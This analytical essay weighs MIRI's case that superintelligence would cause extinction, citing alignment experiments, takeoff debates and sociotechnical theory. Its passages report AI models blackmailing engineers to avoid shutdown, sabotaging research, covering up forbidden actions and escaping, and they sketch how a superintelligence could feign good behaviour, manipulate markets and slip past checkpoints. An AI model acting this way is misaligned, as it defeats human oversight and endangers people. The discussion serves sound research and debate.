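MIRI gives three reasons for expecting a superintelligent AI to have the wrong goals, one of which is that laboratories and researchers do not take the problem seriously enough. Its main example is OpenAI, which announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and acknowledged that existing techniques would not be enough. Ten months later, after a wave of resignations, OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said OpenAI had given it far too few resources.

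Even a developer with excellent security, no deadline and staff as worried as MIRI's would have to grow its systems through training, and would have no reliable way to instil a goal. It would probably refuse to build superintelligence until it had better methods. People would then survive because nobody had built it, which has no bearing on the claim about what would happen if someone did. Testing that claim requires imagining that this developer goes ahead anyway.

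The two technical reasons would then justify expecting a high risk, but MIRI also needs its comparison with evolution to show that the risk exceeds 95%.

The premise about seriousness matters more to MIRI's forecast that nobody will find better methods in time. MIRI's staff doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, and they call this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". Someone would have to identify the few experts who can recognise a deadly proposal, when many people have strong incentives to oversell their own ideas, and give those experts the power to reject every proposal if necessary. MIRI's staff think there are too few such experts now, but with enough time a society could train more and give them that power.

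### Breeding as an alternative to evolution

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings, agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, because developers can shape training deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept managing the breeding carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

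*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the same argument against the book's chapter on evolution. Breeders control their animals' environments, and developers similarly decide what text a model learns from. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that models start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This early understanding makes it more likely that such ideas will shape what the system later pursues, although a system can understand an idea without caring about it.

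If training an AI is more like breeding than natural selection, the developer matters more, just as a breeder who checks for health gets different dogs from one who checks only for looks. But breeders also get results they did not want, such as pugs that struggle to breathe because they were bred for flat faces. Breeders also started with an animal people had known for thousands of years, and dogs never became smarter than the people breeding them. MIRI's staff accept that training is much less random than natural selection, but argue that both find simple solutions that are barely good enough and then build on them. The breeding comparison is a good reason to be less sure of failure, but not to expect success, and Christiano draws only a tentative conclusion from it.

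### Help from AI at human level

A careful developer might not have to align a superintelligence directly. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that it could start with AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take about a year. The developer would ask these systems to produce a successor that it could trust with two-year tasks, then repeat the process, so that no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Many one-year systems could work together to check a single two-year project, or they could test the successor on problems with known answers, taken from historical records.

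The post also quotes the book's reply that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem. According to the book, an AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before the problem had been solved. A commenter on the post adds a practical difficulty: a computer can check whether an AI has cheated on a programming task by altering the tests, but there is no similar check on whether a proposed change will make a smarter system more obedient or help it escape oversight.

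AI systems can already do the easier part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including deception and flattery. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Those methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure, and excluded work where people must judge whether an answer is right. Much of the work of aligning a superintelligence would require such judgement, so the result doesn't answer the commenter's objection.

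The successor plan is also very sensitive to how carefully each step is done. Suppose there are fifty generations, and each has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor. If one failure ruins the rest, the chance that the last system is trustworthy is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 90% per generation, it falls to about 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and a chain would do better if later systems could find and repair the faults they inherited. But they show that if this route works at all, a modest difference in care could decide whether people survive.

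### The first attempt

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI's staff argue that this cannot work with superintelligence, because the failure would kill the people who would have fixed it. They expect many of the problems to appear only when a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, so even a careful developer would have to solve them "on the first critical try".

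Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". His plan is to first ensure that a system follows instructions when it could not successfully go rogue, and then try to extend that good behaviour to dangerous inputs, a step that developers cannot safely practise.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky confuses two claims. He accepts the first, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. For example, researchers can study small models that deceive people and practise catching them. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so good behaviour would never have to survive one enormous leap. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review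 of the book, likewise points out that researchers have already learned a good deal from AI systems' attempts to deceive people, and says the book never proves there is no time to learn more. The reviewer still thinks nobody should be building superintelligence.

People sometimes succeed at a first attempt that allows no repairs, such as landing a probe on another planet. But they rehearse with parts whose behaviour they understand, and being in a rehearsal does not change how a probe behaves.

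Christiano concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem less. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it first. If he is right, the developer's discipline matters more, because a company that treats every fault in a weaker system as a warning will know much more by the critical try than one that hides the fault and carries on.

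### What experiments on training have found

Experiments can test some of this. Earlier tests had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and largely blamed a gap in the safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The company's choice of training material was therefore part of the cause.

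They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each one used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average over the three tests. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
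| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little unless they also gave reasons. The advice was the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma rather than the AI. It still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did best on a broader check for bad behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

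Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, directly on situations like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test might have thought the problem was solved.

Choices made early in training can matter too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values.

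Other results suggest that developers have poor control over what they are changing. Engels and Nanda (2026) studied Google's Gemini in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* and found that removing examples of bad behaviour from the training data often works surprisingly poorly. Gemini seemed to have picked up its tendency to blackmail in one of these contrived tests from an older model that had written its training examples. Removing a small set of those examples did not stop the blackmail, but having a different model write them did. Engels and Nanda do not know what in the examples passes on the behaviour.

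Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is more pessimistic than Kutasov and colleagues. Writing seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, he says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that a developer can do much better by choosing its methods well, but also found that some kinds of training had only narrow effects. By the time Lindsey wrote, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

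### From present models to superintelligence

A fall from 22% to about 1% shows that a developer's choices can affect how models behave. But MIRI could accept all these figures, because its claim is about superintelligence. None of the models tested could have taken over the world, so the experiments didn't show what a model would do if it could. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved and that their methods may not keep working as models improve. They also cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

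Even a perfect test score leaves room for many failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that carried out a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. That might be tolerable in a chatbot, but not in a system where one serious failure could end human life. The calculation also assumes that the real tasks resemble the tests, and a system that could tell it was being tested might pass them all and still fail in use.

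Reading a model's written reasoning can help detect this, but it may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers will therefore depend more on tools that inspect a network's internal workings.

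By the same reasoning, bad behaviour in present models does not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. That is a reasonable position. The experiments make it harder to believe that a careful developer would have almost no chance of success, but they do not show that it would have a good chance.

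### Every existing developer, or every possible one

The claim that everyone dies "whoever builds it" could refer to every existing developer or to every possible one. The first version is far easier to defend. The leading companies use the same basic technique, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete with one another, so if one of them cannot check its system's goals, the others probably can't either. MIRI's list of private companies, militaries, democracies and dictatorships is politically varied, but all of them might use the same technique. It is plausible that a handful of such similar organisations would all fail. If so, no company can justify racing to superintelligence on the grounds that it is more responsible than its rivals.

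The second version has to apply to a developer with thirty years to work, no rivals, thousands of alignment researchers and the authority to stop at every warning. MIRI's staff don't claim that such a developer would fail, because it might find safer methods, which the outcome claim doesn't cover.

A fairer test is a developer that still grows its systems and cannot fully check their goals, but is otherwise as careful as anyone could be. Nobody has shown that its chance of success would be below 5%. A 30% chance of success would refute the outcome claim over this range, though hardly anyone would think the risk worth taking. Competition makes such a patient developer unlikely, so whether to include one in the range depends on whether governments could restrain its rivals.

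## Does it matter what kind of society the system enters?

A superintelligence with the wrong goals would still have to overcome the people, institutions and other machines around it. Whether they could stop it depends largely on how much more capable than them it became, and how suddenly. People were debating both questions more than a decade before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

### Hanson's charge of determinism

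In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of their posts. Hanson titled one of his posts "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism".

Hanson was objecting to Yudkowsky's theory of growth as new and untested, not accusing him of forgetting laws or governments. Yudkowsky had written that history mostly consists of one process improving something else, as natural selection improves wolves without getting any better at selecting. Occasionally, he argued, a change improves the process itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought, and progress speeds up. An AI that could redesign itself would make such improvements continually. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that the pace of history depends mainly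 on which process drives it (natural selection, human culture or a general AI), then on improvements to that process, and only then on ordinary inventions.

Hanson checked the theory against the historical record. The theory implied that the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, but all three seem to have raised them by similar amounts. Writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier societies without much effect, so he guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which needed a dense economy. If so, a machine could have full power to rewrite itself and still lack "the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

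Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had overinterpreted him, and that population and output are poor measures of how fast a process is improving things. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may replace the old kind and leave the land supporting fewer wolves. Growth figures could miss an important change in the same way. That is a fair point, but it left his theory with little historical evidence, as Hanson complained. Yudkowsky said he relied on the theory only for easy questions, such as whether self-improvement would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth transition.

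Hanson's posts about competition deal more directly with society. He thought that a small team cannot get far ahead alone, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

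Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Several are plainly social, including information leaks, shared standards, antitrust law and firms owning shares in each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He thought the most important factor was how directly a competitor's output increases its own ability, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He agreed that social context affects who gets ahead, but expected fast enough feedback to outweigh it.

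### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff". In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how fast takeoff would be. Christiano compared AI with cars, semiconductors and solar panels, which improved fairly steadily as investment grew. He accepted that new ideas sometimes produce a jump, but said they usually start too small to matter and become more predictable as an industry forms around them. He thought Yudkowsky was treating AI like nuclear weapons, the most abrupt case Christiano could think of. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

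Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year from 1980 to 2015. He first put DeepMind's strongest program about six years ahead of that trend and later settled on about ten, which he agreed was a lot more. He attributed the jump to hardly anyone having invested in Go before. That isn't true of AI research today, so Go is a weak precedent for a sudden jump by a single company, though it does show that jumps happen.

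Yudkowsky replied that a technology may be nearly worthless until it is complete. Someone with 95% of what a self-replicating organism needs does not get 95% of the effect, or even 10%. A car that handles 99% of road situations is not much use on ordinary roads. People could build new cities with fenced roads for such cars, but housing laws stop them. He therefore expected AI to have little effect on world output until it could bypass the rest of the economy. In a world with open borders and looser rules on housing and medicine, he could imagine output doubling before AI became dangerous. On this account, institutions do change the course of events, but unhelpfully, because they hold back the early benefits that would have warned people what was coming.

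They also disagreed about how much the speed of takeoff matters. Yudkowsky traced much of the threat to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". Christiano thought misaligned AI would be dangerous at almost any speed, and that a fast takeoff mainly makes it more important to prepare early. A gradual takeoff would therefore not refute the extinction argument by itself, though it would give people time that they might or might not use well.

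*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, identifies how quickly decisive abilities could emerge as one of the questions that divide people. The most common optimistic argument on this question, made by ten speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Only two speakers argued that physical and infrastructural limits would prevent a fast takeover. Most of this optimism is therefore about whether superintelligence will arrive soon, and someone could share it while accepting everything MIRI says about what would follow.

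### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed account of how society slows a technology down. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", they count even electricity and the internet as normal. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. The table adapts an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

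| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Developers have to find and fix errors that matter in real cases |
| Adoption | A lawyer who starts using the tool | People need time to learn what it does well |
| Diffusion | Law firms that reorganise their work around it | Liability, regulation and the need for many people to change together |

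Faster progress in AI methods does little to speed up their adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because it is hard to check whether a complicated model is safe. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but this took over two decades because each round of practice put people at risk.

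Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology. Those tools now include AI, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting political events, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a superintelligence would find it harder to talk people into giving it laboratories or weapons.

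The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers that people have often mistaken the best performer so far for the best possible one. In 1980, for example, an observer might have thought that no one could forecast politics better than professional pundits. Researchers later identified ordinary people who did much better, and then found that teams of them did better still. This is a good reason not to assume that human ability is the limit, but it doesn't show that persuasion has much room for improvement.

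Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. For harms that these measures don't prevent, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their best example is software that searches for security flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided experts for years and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive because defenders had the same software and better access to the systems they were protecting. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous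 materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

They prefer these measures to restrictions on AI companies partly because restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would bring only a short delay. They acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the American government is bad at coordinating them.

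Although Kapoor and Narayanan argue that slow diffusion explains why AI has not yet transformed the labour market, they concede in the same essay that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They are writing about human attackers, but a superintelligence trying to take over would be in the same position. The slow adoption that delays AI's benefits would therefore give little protection against such a system, and safety would depend mostly on control and resilience.

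### The exchange with the AI 2027 team

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI companies that automate their own research and soon have superintelligence. The project's researchers accept that hospitals and courts will be slow to change, but argue that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users. In their scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its latest model to develop the next one without finding new customers, and it has expert staff and faces little regulation. Any resulting superintelligence could then help remove the other obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials responsible for them. OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 that a system can do harm outside a company before the company has sold it to anyone.

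The AI Futures Project also doubts that AI will always learn slowly. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so two decades of work on self-driving cars may mostly show how inefficiently present systems learn. Its researchers discuss defence using a joke from computer security, that your opponent is either Mossad or not Mossad. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but it won't stop an intelligence agency that is determined to get you. Intelligence agencies themselves check their staff's loyalty as well as securing their computers. The AI Futures Project thinks control will work while AI is close to human level and give people time to develop something better, but will fail against a much more capable system.

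Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the machine, and a better design cannot remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. According to *At a glance*, a list of their essays, in August 2026 they found early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That finding concerns present agents, but the two sides disagree mainly about what later ones will do.

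*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two teams published in Asterisk in 2025, defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both teams say that AI is a normal technology before that point, but that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take longer, with a system becoming that capable only by learning from the world as people use it.

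The context test concerns what would happen in different societies if superintelligence arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly deny that it could arrive in the way MIRI imagines, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. If it came within ten years anyway, they would consider their own framework to have failed. Their essay therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that a laboratory could suddenly produce a superintelligence, but much less reason to expect that society would survive one.

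### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue in Noema that a superintelligence, if one existed, would need people. Humans mine the metals, ship them, make the chips, run the power stations and lay the cables. A machine that killed them would soon stop working, so Richards and colleagues expect it to preserve humanity, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each major step towards one would give people a chance to reconsider. Governments would have another chance to reconsider when deciding whether to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

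Richards and colleagues also dispute the idea that greater intelligence leads to the extinction of less intelligent species. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. The example shows that a species doesn't need intelligence to wipe out others, but it doesn't rule out that an intelligent one might do the same.

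*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a formal argument. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. People can intervene at any checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

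Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the checkpoints that come after superintelligence. By definition, the system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and shape public opinion, and so get resources that nobody meant to give it. Richards and colleagues compare defence against such manipulation to training people to recognise phishing emails. That seems optimistic, because the system would be much cleverer than the people providing the training.

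Most of the methods that Swoboda and colleagues describe are ways of getting help from people. A superintelligence that has made a fortune on the stock market still needs someone to run the power station. Richards and colleagues are right that this dependence matters, though it could end once machines can do the work. Until then, a patient system would have good reason to be useful and let people automate the economy for their own profit. The more automated a society's economy already is when superintelligence arrives, the less time its people would have, and their survival would depend on whether they noticed the danger in that time.

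The number of checkpoints can also mislead. If there were five and people had an even chance of stopping the system at each, the chance of stopping it somewhere would be

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

This assumes that success at each checkpoint is independent of success at the others. If the system can hide its intentions, people may fail at all five checkpoints for the same reason. MIRI's count of possible methods of attack has the same weakness, since the lack of one laboratory could block them all. A useful checkpoint would work even if people trusted the machine. One example is a rule that no computer may launch a nuclear weapon, however reliable it seems.

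### What people are already handing over

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to demand proof of reliability before giving a system important decisions. That demand would screen out a clumsy system, but not one that behaved well in order to gain power. Customers may also ask for less proof than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an online discussion of their views, considers a future in which chief executives leave even high-level strategy to AI. One participant points out that the executives might spread these decisions over many narrow systems, which would at least keep any one system from making them all.

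The two sides cite very different figures on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Both figures could be right, because "help with clinical decisions" covers much more than a second opinion. In another survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

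The economic evidence also points both ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the uptake of AI as unprecedentedly fast, which suggests that AI may face lower barriers to diffusion than earlier technologies did. But it finds no effect on the economy as a whole so far, and mixed results on individual tasks. Electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, so these findings fit either slow integration or the early stage of growth that later becomes steep.

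Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to have small economic effects at this stage. So would Yudkowsky, who predicted in 2021 that output would show little until very late, so small effects do little to decide between their views. Weak productivity growth is good evidence that firms take time to reorganise, but very little evidence about whether a single system could become dangerous inside one company.

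Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against measuring diffusion by how many people have access to a tool. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. But how often people use a tool matters less for safety. If someone connects an AI agent to their email and bank account, tries it twice and forgets about it, the agent adds nothing to productivity but keeps whatever power those accounts give it.

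### How large the gap is and how fast it opens

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives further reasons to expect AI to go well beyond human ability. People can copy an AI system together with everything it has learned, and can give it a far larger working memory than a human has. Progress might still slow if extra computing power brought diminishing returns. But the defenders would also have AI, so who wins would depend on how far the dangerous system was ahead of theirs, however large its advantage over unaided humans.

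A simple model shows how this depends on both technology and society. Suppose AI's ability doubles every d weeks, and the defenders get equally capable systems L weeks after the leader does. The leader's advantage is then

2^(L/d)

No single number really measures ability, so these results are only illustrations:

| AI's ability doubles every | Defenders are 13 weeks behind | Defenders are 1 week behind |
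|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| 4 weeks | About 10 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | 2 times |

If AI capability doubles every year, a three-month delay hardly matters and ordinary institutions could probably keep up, but if it doubles every week, the same delay leaves defenders too far behind to catch up. Hardly any government can pass a law or repair a power grid in a week, so society could help only through arrangements made beforehand, such as giving defenders access to new models before anyone else.

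Defenders with an equally capable AI might still fail to protect people. Their AI would be trained in much the same way and might also have the wrong goals, in which case people could lose whichever system won. Attack may also be easier than defence, as it seems to be with engineered diseases, where one success could outweigh many failures. But defenders also have advantages, including physical control of power supplies and data centres, and a superintelligence only slightly ahead would risk destruction if it attacked and failed.

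The speed of takeoff also depends partly on social choices about how much computing power companies devote to automated research, whether they keep the results secret, and whether governments let them continue. Both teams in the Asterisk statement agree that a secret, rapid gain in AI capabilities would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. A society that required companies to disclose such gains would be better placed to prevent a large gap from opening, even if no society could do much once one opened.

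If a superintelligence with the wrong goals appeared suddenly and was thousands of times more capable than anything the defenders had, the differences between existing societies would probably not save anyone, so the outcome claim is plausible across those societies. If that gap in capability opened over years, MIRI would also have to show that nearly every society would waste the warning. Some would waste it. OpenAI had strong reasons to pay attention when its agents escaped in 2026, and still did not deal with the problem within two months. But one company's record over one summer doesn't show what governments would do with several years and a series of worse incidents.

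## How sociotechnical accounts explain what technologies do

For about fifty years, historians and sociologists have collected cases in which social arrangements changed what a technology did. They have built several theories from these cases, and critics who call the extinction argument deterministic usually have one of them in mind. The theories differ in many ways, but according to all of them, knowing everything about a machine would not be enough to know what would happen once people had it. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that institutions will slow AI down is a view of the same kind.

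### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel went further with each turn, but the rider sat on top and could fall a long way. By the end of the century most cyclists rode a "safety" bicycle, with two wheels of similar size, a chain and air-filled tyres. The obvious explanation is that the safety bicycle replaced the Ordinary because it was a better machine.

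Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, thought this explained nothing, because people at the time disagreed about what "better" meant. Their theory, the social construction of technology, first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people to whom a machine means the same thing. For the Ordinary, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Young men liked the danger, which gave them a chance to show off. Women in long skirts could hardly ride it. The Ordinary was a fine sporting machine to one group and a menace to another, so the groups wanted designers to solve different problems. Pinch and Bijker call this variation in meaning interpretative flexibility.

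The dispute ends in "closure", when the groups no longer see a problem and the design settles. Sometimes a manufacturer announces that the problem is solved, as one did by advertising a high-wheeler bicycle as almost perfectly safe. In other cases the problem changes. John Dunlop introduced his air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, which didn't bother sporting cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly and impractical. But it turned out to be faster, and according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes, it won as a solution to the "need for speed". *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that, on this theory, design work stops when the relevant groups accept that a machine works for them, whether or not it works "in some objective sense".

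The tyre also shows the limits of the groups' power, because they decided that speed mattered but not that air tyres would be faster than solid ones. The bicycle historian Nick Clayton later objected that Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor histories of cycling. His objection weakens the bicycle as evidence, though the ideas have since proved useful in studies of many other machines.

### Systems that harden with age

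The historian Thomas Hughes found similar variety in a much larger technology, the electricity supply of whole cities. His *Networks of Power* (1983) compares Berlin, Chicago and London. Engineers in all three could buy much the same generators and cables, but one company came to dominate Chicago, while Berlin had a few big power stations run in partnership with the city. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and just before the First World War the city still had about 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies.

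This is close to a test of how much context matters, because the technology was roughly the same in each city and the politics differed. All three cities got electric light, but the structure of the industry depended heavily on the city. This fits Dafoe's point that outcomes look varied up close and uniform from further away.

Hughes also developed the concept of technological momentum to explain why such choices become hard to undo. A young system is easy to redirect because few people depend on it. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, expensive plants, suppliers and favorable laws, which keep it going in the same direction.

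One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. Germany needed ammonia for explosives in the First World War. After the war BASF had enormous plants and many engineers skilled in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for other uses for them, first making methanol and then trying to make petrol from coal. The petrol cost too much to compete with petrol made from natural oil. By 1933 BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested so heavily that it made an agreement with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for its synthetic petrol.

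Momentum can be broken. Hughes gave the example of the American car industry, which turned to smaller cars after 1973 under combined pressure from oil prices, foreign competitors and new regulations.

### Machines that favour one kind of politics

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gave machines themselves more weight. He argued that they can be political in two ways.

The design of a technology can settle a dispute in one group's favour. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could make it pay. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. For years the research had served the interests of farmers who were already big, though Langdon Winner did not think anyone had plotted against small farmers. A different research programme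 could have helped different people.

Winner argued that other technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular kind of authority. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which democracies and dictatorships alike have to guard under a strict chain of command. He warned that people often call such arrangements necessary when they are only convenient, but he thought the necessity was sometimes real.

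The outcome claim is that superintelligence leads to the same result in every society that has it, which is an extreme version of this second idea. Anyone who accepts Winner's account of the bomb therefore cannot dismiss the outcome claim just because of its form, and has to ask whether superintelligence is more like the bomb or the harvester.

### Accidents in which the parts work

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the cooling. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that each failure was trivial alone and had a backup, and that the structure of the system caused the accident.

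A system is prone to such accidents when it is complex, meaning that its parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. In such a system, a major accident becomes more likely over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety", according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on an American health agency's website. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* They contrast nuclear plants with universities, which are also complex but loosely coupled, so a university can find a replacement for a professor who is unable to teach.

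A little arithmetic shows why nobody can check every interaction. A system with n parts has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, which a patient engineer could test one by one. A thousand parts make 499,500, before counting any trouble that needs three parts at once.

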